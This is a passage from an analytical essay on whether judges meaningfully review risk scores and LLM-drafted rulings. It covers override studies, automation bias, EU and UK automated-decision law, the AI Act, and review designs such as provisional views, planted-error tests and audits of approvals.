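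It is harder to find out whether the score reduced errors, because outcomes are again missing for the defendants whom the judge did not release on a promise. Random assignment solves this problem. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would miss a hearing if released on a promise, *r* the share whom the judge released on a promise and who did miss one, and *b* the share who had to pay bail. The judge wrongly released *r* and rightly required bail from *p* − *r*. The remaining bail decisions, *b* − (*p* − *r*), were unnecessary. The two kinds of error add up to 2*r* + *b* − *p*. Nobody knows *p*, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out.

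With the early counts, this calculation gives an error rate that is 0.8 percentage points higher with the score than without it for missed hearings, and 1.7 points lower for new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement, but each group had fewer than 950 cases, so the trial could have missed a real change of a few percentage points. They also found that either the score or an LLM deciding alone would have made more errors than the judge, although LLMs have improved considerably since their 2024 paper.

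The judge could compare the score with other information. A police officer's sworn account of the arrest was available in every case, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. A reviewer who sees only a machine's summary has much less to compare it with.

### Overrides and who makes good ones

Judges elsewhere also override risk scores often, usually without improving the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a US city. When judges there overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, about six of the 62 judges, were those described earlier who beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

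If a judge overrides an algorithm at random, *d* and *f* are equal. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 30% of cases and she overrides a fifth of its recommendations. In every 100 cases she corrects 6 errors and adds 14, so the error rate rises to 38%. She is not rubber-stamping, but the defendants would have been better off if she had accepted every recommendation. Frequent overrides are therefore weak evidence that review works.

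Overrides can also look like errors when the judge has aims other than reducing reoffending. Virginia courts introduced a risk score for sentencing, which was used to recommend keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested they had other objectives. For example, a judge may believe that a young offender deserves a lighter sentence even if young people reoffend more often, but her decision counts as a mistake if reoffending is the only measure.

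The same freedom to depart from recommendations can also let prejudice in. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia departures related to age, marital status and employment were towards leniency, but black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The score did influence judges. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

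### Do judges defer to machines?

Some legal scholars expect judges to rely so heavily on supporting tools that the tools gradually replace them, a change hidden by the fact that a human still signs the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, by contrast, find no sign of over-reliance in the studies of risk scores, and they think the declining influence of the Virginia score should calm fears of automation bias. In one laboratory experiment they review, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

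For risk scores, the review has better evidence than the scholars who expect judges to defer, because it draws on actual court decisions, while they rely largely on studies from other fields. Albright's results are an exception, since recommendations changed bail decisions even though they gave judges no new information. But those results concern marginal cases, in which a judge has no strong view of her own and a recommendation protects her from blame. Judges can regularly override a score and still rely on it when they are unsure.

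Judges are also not generally reluctant to follow advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, in which judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges may follow prosecutors more readily than scores because prosecutors are familiar and give reasons in terms judges use themselves, whereas a score is just a number. Or judges and prosecutors may simply agree about which defendants are dangerous. If the first explanation is right, judges may defer more to LLM drafts than to scores, because the drafts also include legal reasons.

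### From scores to drafts

The review covers only risk scores, and its findings may not apply to AI-generated drafts, partly because a draft is much more work to reject. A bail judge who disagrees with a score can make the other choice just as quickly. Suppose a housing judge needs 4 minutes to approve a draft order and 90 minutes to write her own. If she has 12 drafts to deal with in an afternoon and doubts three of them, rewriting those three would take four and a half hours, which gives her a strong incentive to suppress her doubts.

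A judge can also see a draft before she has formed a view. If she gets only a score estimating whether the tenant would keep up instalments, she still has to find out why the tenant fell behind. A complete draft includes an answer to that question, so a judge who starts with the draft may never ask the question herself. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

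The Mississippi order with invented quotations and people shows that a bad draft can get past a federal judge, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Surveys do not help much either, because nearly all the Brazilian judges who use AI say they always review its output. We need an experiment in which judges review complete drafts that contain known errors. Neither Worledge and colleagues nor the earlier legal experiments they discuss did this.

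Two of those earlier experiments involved law students and used models that are now old. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4 saved a lot of time but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 206 students work with legal complaints. When AI highlighted important passages, the students needed 30% less time with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

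Worledge and colleagues came closer to testing human review. Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, checked debt files against seven requirements. For each, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations from the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, with up to ten minutes per case.

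With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, and they needed 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's errors. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the assistant got right, but this affected few cases. The students did not simply rubber-stamp its recommendations, although they knew they were taking part in an experiment and had a limited number of cases to review.

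The students' review was only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, the error rate was about 7.3% for the assistant alone and about 6.3% for the students who used it. If the students corrected 60% of its errors, the formula implies they also overturned almost 4% of its correct recommendations, which would have cancelled out most of the benefit. On one requirement, whether the claimant was asking for more than the original claim, the students were less accurate than the assistant alone.

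How errors are counted matters a great deal for the most serious defects. Each group of students made 204 case reviews, 11 of which involved a defect that should have prevented the ruling. The table compares their results with those of a court that approves everything.

| | Approving every request | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defects missed, out of 11 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
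| Sound requests rejected, out of 193 | 0 | about 35 | about 17 |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Approving every request produces the fewest errors here because most requests are sound. But a defendant can lose part of her wages over a debt that nobody could lawfully collect, whereas a claimant with a sound request can presumably submit it again. The students with the assistant caught nine serious defects and wrongly rejected about 17 sound requests, or roughly two for each defect they caught. So their review was better than approving everything if an unlawful ruling is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary rejection. These figures are rough because there were only 11 serious defects.

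The results may not apply to court staff, who have more experience than the students but less time. The students also worked through an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use and which may have made even the unassisted group more careful. At the average speeds in the experiment, checking all seven requirements took nearly six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it. The staff in Los Angeles have only four minutes, so the assistant might let them finish a check they now have to cut short. If the court used the time saved to give them more cases, the checks would become rushed again.

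## What the law requires of a human reviewer

If a European public body gave its staff four minutes to check a 55-page file, the law might treat their decisions as automated even though a person had approved each one. The test in EU and UK data protection law is whether that person played a meaningful part in the decision. Other rules apply to the software, or to judges who use it. Most of them describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but few provide a way to tell whether she has done it.

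### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An eviction order has legal effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions, which apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

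The word "solely" would make the rule easy to avoid if any signature counted as human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities therefore said, in guidelines adopted in 2017, that human involvement must be more than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of decision-making. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A person known as OQ had been refused a loan because of a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling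 Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the process so that the score counted as mere preparation. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, they also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

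The judgment does not define how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so it did not have to develop a test. A high rate of agreement between decisions and recommendations would be a poor test, because a judge may reach the recommended result without having seen the recommendation, as often happened in the Wisconsin bail trial. To show that its judges did not draw strongly on a score, a court would have to compare their decisions with decisions made without it.

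SCHUFA was also about contracts, so courts would have to extend it to cover a score that a court service gives its own judges. If they did, a draft ruling that judges almost always sign could itself be the automated decision, and the signature would not exempt it from Article 22.

Enforcement has so far involved easier cases. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. It says people now take part in these decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The authority found that the deactivations had been fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how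 much a human reviewer has to do.

Article 22 is harder to enforce against a court than against a company. To protect judicial independence, the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, and UK law restricts the UK regulator in the same way. A tenant who suspects that a judge approved a draft without reading it would normally have to raise this on appeal. The exemption does not cover benefits offices or tax authorities. Criminal courts in the EU come under a separate directive on law enforcement, which contains a similar rule on automated decisions.

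Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it, but an early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the change, according to the digital rights campaign group EDRi (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament must also approve any new text.

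### Court software under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar tools in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, exempts systems used for purely ancillary administrative tasks. It also states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain human. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

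A binding exemption in Article 6 covers systems that do not materially influence a decision's outcome, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It never covers a system that profiles people. In the eviction case, a tool that sorts the bank statements by date would probably be exempt. A tool that estimates whether the tenant will keep up instalments profiles her, so it would not be exempt. A tool that drafts the order applies the law to her case, so it probably would not be exempt either.

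Summaries are harder to classify. A supplier could call summarising a file preparatory, yet leaving the transfer of 450 out of a summary may determine whether the tenant keeps her flat. The supplier makes the first assessment of how its system should be classified and must document it. Systems that were not designed for courts are also hard to classify, because the category depends on a system's intended purpose. An organisation that gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's legal duties, but it is unclear whether this applies to a single judge who pastes a file into one.

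For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system.

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could show that a judge was *able* to reject the draft order by pointing to its training records, the supplier's instructions and the system's logs, which it would generally have to keep for at least six months. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or require her to open the underlying file, and the court need not measure how many errors its judges catch.

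The duty on automation bias is especially easy to meet formally. A supplier could put a warning on the screen, and a court could add an hour of training. But a judge who knows that people over-rely on machines may still miss the transfer because the summary looks complete.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court systems. The EU adopted that law on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

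### The UK test since February 2026

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, set out in Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

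Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they inform the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

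Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data. A system could use the hospital letter to decide the eviction on its own only if the tenant had explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if the law required or authorised the decision and a substantial public interest justified using the letter. A contract can replace the legal authorisation, but the public interest is still necessary. A system that never reads the letter avoids this restriction, even though it is more likely to get the case wrong.

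The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count. Meanwhile, the ICO has proposed five criteria in a draft chapter of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making). The table applies them to a reviewer of draft eviction orders. The evidence and open questions in the table are illustrations, not part of the ICO's draft.

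| The reviewer should | Possible evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point when she can still affect it | The system recorded that she opened the draft before the order went out | How long she must spend on it |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Reviewers have changed earlier drafts | Whether someone who has never changed one can qualify |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | She can reject a draft without asking a superior | Whether a daily quota takes that freedom away |
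| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | She has passed a test on its known errors | How well anyone can understand the logic of an LLM |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Her note discusses the transfer and the hospital letter | Whether she may rely on a summary to find them |

The criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the human took part. The criteria apply directly to officials who decide on visas or benefits, but they can only be a yardstick for judges because of the limit on the regulator's powers.

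The draft's definition of a decision could leave a large gap. If a machine only applies a simple rule a person set in advance, the ICO considers that the person made the decision. Its example is a business that has chosen which payment cards to accept. Software that compares the tenant's arrears with the two-month threshold may therefore not be making a decision. Robodebt also applied fixed rules, so the officials behind a British version might argue that they made the decision themselves when they chose to average people's income. The ICO could reply that calculating someone's debt from their earnings is more than accepting or declining a card. The draft does list tax liabilities among the outcomes with legal effects, but it does not define the limits of a simple rule.

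Human *intervention*, which a person requests after an automated decision, is separate from human involvement in making that decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, another draft chapter, the ICO says the reviewer should see the original facts the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation has a month to act on a request, and up to two more months if the case is complex. If an order took effect after 14 days, the tenant could lose her flat before the reply was due.

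Organisations should also monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent changes to the system's decisions may mean that it is faulty, and constant agreement can also be a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also said then that reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the system. That addresses the problem of blame, but a written policy is weak evidence of how an organisation will treat an official whose override goes wrong.

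The ICO has reason not to accept an organisation's own description of its practice. It spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software, and many said that the tools only supported human decisions. But according to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites more favourable survey figures, in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, as are the claims of Brazilian judges who say they always review what AI writes.

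The guidance was probably still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer. But *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still referred to the ICO's "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products". That phrase could also mean other documents, such as the statutory code of practice on AI, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account where relevant.

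### Police and intelligence services

The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains parallel provisions for law enforcement in sections 50A to 50D. They use the same test of meaningful involvement but cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may not know there was a decision to challenge, so his protection depends on an internal review that he cannot see.

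A decision by the intelligence services does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who approves 1,000 recommendations without reading them would pass this test, because she could have rejected each one, but she would fail the test that applies to a benefits office.

### Rules written for judges

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first published in December 2023 and revised since, relies mainly on judges' personal responsibility. Judges answer for everything issued in their name and must check information from an AI tool before relying on it. The guidance advises that AI can be useful for summarising text, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently.

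Judges do not generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a ruling, so the parties may never learn that the judge used AI. The ruling is then the main evidence that the judge checked the AI's output. Readers can find an invented case in it, but they cannot tell whether the judge compared the summary with the bank statements. The guidance also does not specify how a judge should check a summary for omissions without reading the whole file.

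In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for the state's lower courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to reach findings, decide on relief or write orders and judgments. They may use approved tools for limited purposes if they verify the results, and courts must record each use, including how a person checked it. An inspector could compare that record with the case file. Summaries are again the weak point, because a judge who takes the arrears figure from an AI summary has arguably used AI to reach a finding.

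Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis denied prosecutors' claim that he took part in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, including fleeing from the police. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept secret how the program weighted its factors, so he could not test the score's accuracy.

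The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing a score must include a warning to the judge about its limits, including that its weighting is secret and that it is based on data about groups. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

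A higher court can check whether a ruling names factors other than the risk score, but it cannot easily check whether those factors would have led to the same sentence without the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are not good at identifying what influenced them. If rolling dice can shift the sentences that legal experts propose, a high risk rating may also shift a judge's sentence, and the judge can still find respectable reasons for it.

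The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads them learns to be cautious but not how much less weight to give the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. A busy trial judge is unlikely to understand it better.

### Could a machine be a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not say that the tribunal must be human. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal consists of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. This supports Vos's view that an AI probably does not qualify. But the case was about the irregular appointment of a human judge, so the court did not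 have to consider whether a machine could qualify.

Even if a machine cannot be a tribunal, it might be able to make the first decision. The Strasbourg court has long accepted decisions by bodies that do not meet the requirements of Article 6, as long as the person can then go to a court with full power to reconsider the facts and the law. A fresh hearing before a judge would fit that principle. The court has accepted a narrower review in some administrative cases, so it is unclear how much a judge would have to re-examine after software makes a decision.

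Article 6 also matters when a human judge signs an AI's draft. The Strasbourg court expects tribunals to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly and to give reasons. If the ruling ignored the tenant's argument about the hospital, she could point to the omission. But an LLM could easily add a paragraph addressing the argument, and the tenant would then have almost no way to prove that the judge had never personally considered it.

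## How to structure a review that can change the outcome

A polished ruling shows little about how the judge reached it, so a court that wants real review has to set the order in which she works. If she reads the AI draft first and the file only when she has time, she will see the case much as the draft presents it. In the sequence below, she starts with the file and leaves a record that someone else can check.

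| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source file | Facts missing from the summary or the draft | Much of the reading time that AI was meant to save |
| Record a provisional view before seeing the draft | Anchoring on the draft | A few minutes per file, and some good advice rejected |
| Compare that view with the draft | Conflicts that the judge would otherwise not notice | Small if the two agree |
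| Give reasons for agreeing as well as for departing | Approval as the easier and safer choice | Writing time, and a temptation to use stock phrases |
| Have the time and authority to depart | Quotas and fear of blame | Fewer files per judge |

### Reading the file

In the eviction case, the judge would begin with the ledger, the bank statements and the letters. If the AI's summary left out the transfer of 450, she could find it in these records. Later steps cannot make up for skipping this one, because a provisional view based on the summary would have the same gap as the draft, and the two would agree.

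Reading everything takes a lot of time, and in a fraud case with 100,000 documents it is impossible. Two quicker methods still bring the original material to the judge's attention. AI can highlight passages in the documents themselves, which saved law students time in an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, whereas summaries did not. The court can also show each side the AI's summary and ask what is missing. The tenant knows that she paid 450 and has every reason to say so. This check fails if one side is absent, as in most of the Los Angeles debt cases, or too ill to answer, so those are the files a judge most needs to read in full.

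### A provisional view before the draft

After reading the file and hearing the parties, the judge writes short answers to the questions that decide the case. Was the 450 rent or payment for a repair? Did the tenant have a reasonable opportunity to pay? If at least part of the claim succeeds, should the order be suspended, and on what terms? The software shows her the draft only after she has saved her answers. Wilson and colleagues treat whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's own contribution as a basic choice in designing any such system.

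Experiments outside the law suggest that it matters when a reviewer sees the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were simply given a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a court should not expect judges to welcome similar requirements.

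Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea on professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays, and some recorded provisional answers before they saw the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

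A provisional view therefore makes a reviewer more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. This helps the court if she is usually right when she disagrees with the system, but hurts it if she is like the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random. The sample was also small, and a radiologist marking an X-ray has less to write down than a judge deciding whether a tenant who spent ten days in hospital still had a reasonable opportunity to pay.

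### Comparing the two and giving reasons

The judge then compares her answers with the draft point by point. If she noted that the 450 was rent, her figure for the arrears is 1,650, which is below the threshold, while the draft's is 2,100. Because the figures differ, she goes back to the bank statement and the landlord's account of the repair. If she had read only the draft, she might have accepted 2,100 without noticing that anyone disputed it.

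Many organisations would ask for an explanation only when a reviewer overrides the system. That makes approving less work than overriding, when it is already safer for the reviewer if something later goes wrong. Requiring a reason for approvals too removes the difference in effort. The reason has to mention something in the file that could have led to another result. For example, a reviewer could write "The landlord's invoice shows a repair costing 450, so I accept that the payment was not rent", but not just "I have reviewed the draft and agree".

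Having to answer for a decision may reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In another experiment, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price. The price influenced the experts less if they first had to think of arguments against it. A court could similarly ask the judge to write down the best argument against the draft before she signs it.

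None of these researchers tested judges reviewing drafts by an LLM. The requirement is also easy to evade, since a judge in a hurry can paste the same sentence into every file or have an LLM write the reasons. A court can detect pasted sentences by looking for identical wording. Reasons written by an LLM are harder to detect, although an auditor who compares them with the judge's provisional answers may notice inconsistencies.

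### Time and authority to depart

A judge's disagreement with an AI draft can affect the outcome only if she is able to act on it. If her caseload leaves no time to rewrite an order, a policy that lets her reject drafts will not help. The court could count a rewritten order as more work than an approved one when it measures her workload, or let her pass a doubtful case to a colleague who decides it from the beginning. It should also investigate mistaken approvals in the same way as mistaken overrides.

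Reviewers also need to be motivated. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a list of four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. A court can grant the power by issuing a rule, but a reviewer's intention depends partly on what the work is like.

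The researchers gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer, to find out how experts experience such work. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline answers, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

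The study was qualitative and did not establish which approach catches the most errors. Looking for typical mistakes makes sense if the court knows what they are, but a judge who reviewed only the files they enjoyed would leave the rest to the AI. If a court can review only some files, it should select them by risk, add a random sample, and admit that it has delegated the others.

### Why override rates are not enough

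A court that follows this sequence still needs to know whether it works. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose that judges in each of two courts override 3% of drafts and, for simplicity, that every override corrects an error.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with errors | 4% | 20% |
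| Errors that judges correct | 75% | 15% |
| Drafts overridden | 3% | 3% |
| Errors that remain | 1% | 17% |

The override rate cannot distinguish the two courts, although the second leaves 17 times as many errors. Setting a target override rate would make things worse, because judges required to override 10% of drafts could do so by changing trivial details. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect that person has and what evidence supports it. To answer, the court needs to know how many errors the drafts contained.

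### Planted errors

A court can take drafts from closed cases, or write fictional case files, and insert the kinds of mistakes the system makes. For example, one summary omits a payment, another draft presents an allegation as a finding, and a third cites a real ruling for a point it does not support. Judges then review these drafts together with sound ones.

If judges catch 42 of 60 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, but with only 60 errors, chance could easily have shifted the result. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 80%, and the court would need roughly four times as many planted errors to halve its width. Results for particular kinds of error are even less certain. If 10 of the 60 errors were omissions and judges caught 7, the interval would be about 40% to 89%.

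The test needs sound drafts because a judge who rejected every draft would catch every error. Suppose the test also includes 240 sound drafts and judges wrongly overturn 12 of them, or 5%. If the system errs in 5% of real cases, the earlier formula gives a final error rate of 6.25%, so this review would add more errors than it removed.

Reviewers may also do better in a test than in ordinary work, because the test contains more errors. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the court's test, a fifth of the drafts contain errors. To lower the rate to a more realistic 2%, the court would have to spread its 60 errors over 3,000 drafts, most of them real drafts that judges had to review anyway.

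To test judges, the court should put invented files containing errors into the ordinary queue, with a technical block that stops any resulting order from going out. It must not plant errors in live files, because a real tenant could lose her home if the judge missed one. It should also tell judges that tests take place, but not when. Airports test and train security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. Regular tests may keep reviewers attentive as well as measure their performance.

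### Second decisions and audits of agreements

Planted errors can measure detection only where there is a correct answer. Suspending an eviction on payment of 100 a month and suspending it on payment of 130 may both be lawful, so neither figure can be planted as an error. In such cases, a court can instead measure how strongly the draft influences the judge's choice.

For a random sample of files, the court asks a second judge to decide without seeing the draft or the first judge's ruling, then compares both decisions with the draft. If the judges who saw the drafts matched them in 95% of cases and those who hadn't seen them matched in 70%, the drafts changed about a quarter of the decisions. The Wisconsin bail trial used the same comparison and found a much smaller effect. The drafts may have helped the judges avoid mistakes, so to find out whether the changes did harm, experienced colleagues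 would have to read the files on which the judges differed, without knowing which judge made which decision.

Two judges can also disagree when neither has seen a draft, so the court needs a smaller set of files that two judges decide unaided. Without this comparison, ordinary differences between judges could look like an effect of AI.

An audit of agreements covers the drafts that judges approved, which override statistics don't cover. Auditors draw a random sample of these drafts and check them against the source files. The Los Angeles audit of granted requests worked this way, and it revealed defects that no count of rejections could have shown. If auditors find 3 wrong rulings in a sample of 100 approvals, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 8.5%. Unlike a test with planted errors, an audit also lets the court correct wrong rulings, but only if the court allows someone to reopen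 them.

These checks could threaten judicial independence, since a ministry could put pressure on judges by grading each of them on how often they agreed with its software. Judges or a judicial council should therefore run the tests and use the results to decide whether to keep the system. Publishing results for the court as a whole would inform the public without ranking individual judges.

### What saving is left

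At two minutes per file, a judge can approve 1,000 drafts in about 33 hours. At 30 minutes per file, she needs 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. The half hour might consist of 20 minutes for reading, five for the provisional view and five for comparing and giving reasons. The Los Angeles auditors needed about 14 minutes to read a typical debt file, so 20 is enough for a file of that kind. At their pace, the 140-page eviction file would take 36 minutes, which is more than the 20 allowed.

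Whether a thorough review still saves time depends mostly on how long the ruling takes to write. In the table, a judge without AI reads for 20 minutes and then writes the ruling. A judge who reviews properly spends 30 minutes on each file and rewrites 200 of the 1,000 drafts from scratch.

| | Without AI | Two-minute approval | Thirty-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling takes 90 minutes to write | 1,833 hours | 33 hours | 800 hours |
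| Ruling takes 15 minutes to write | 583 hours | 33 hours | 550 hours |

For long rulings, the court still saves more than half the time. For short ones it saves 6%, and testing could take more time than that. Blind second decisions in 200 files, at 25 minutes each, would take about 83 hours, while the saving is 33 hours. Courts most want AI for high-volume, repetitive cases with short rulings, where the large saving comes from not reading the file.

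A court can shorten the reading without abandoning it, for instance by using an assistant that quotes the file, like the one Worledge and colleagues tested. Such tools suit a checklist of formal requirements better than an open standard. The court could also decide that some steps, such as sorting bank statements by date, need no review, and spend the time saved on the hospital letter.

### Ben Green's proposal

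A judge cannot do much of this alone, because she does not know which errors she missed and does not control her workload or the choice of software. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act is too big a task for the judges who use them to do alone.

Ben Green wants to move the responsibility to the institution. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he proposed that a public body should have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, including empirical evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The body would then have to publish this justification for public review and approval before adopting the system.

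Green's proposal would require the housing court to test its judges on drafts with planted errors before adopting a drafting tool. At present, a court can buy the tool, tell its judges to check the drafts, and discover years later that they missed many errors. If judges caught 42 of 60 planted errors in the test, the public could debate whether 70% is good enough when people's homes are at stake. If they caught 15, the court would have to change the review or give up the tool.

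Legal scholars mainly object that institutions eager to use AI will produce strained justifications to get around the restriction. In their view, Green's proposal makes it harder to bring AI into judging covertly but does not prevent it. They prefer the open choice between judge and machine described earlier, even if it leads to a ban.

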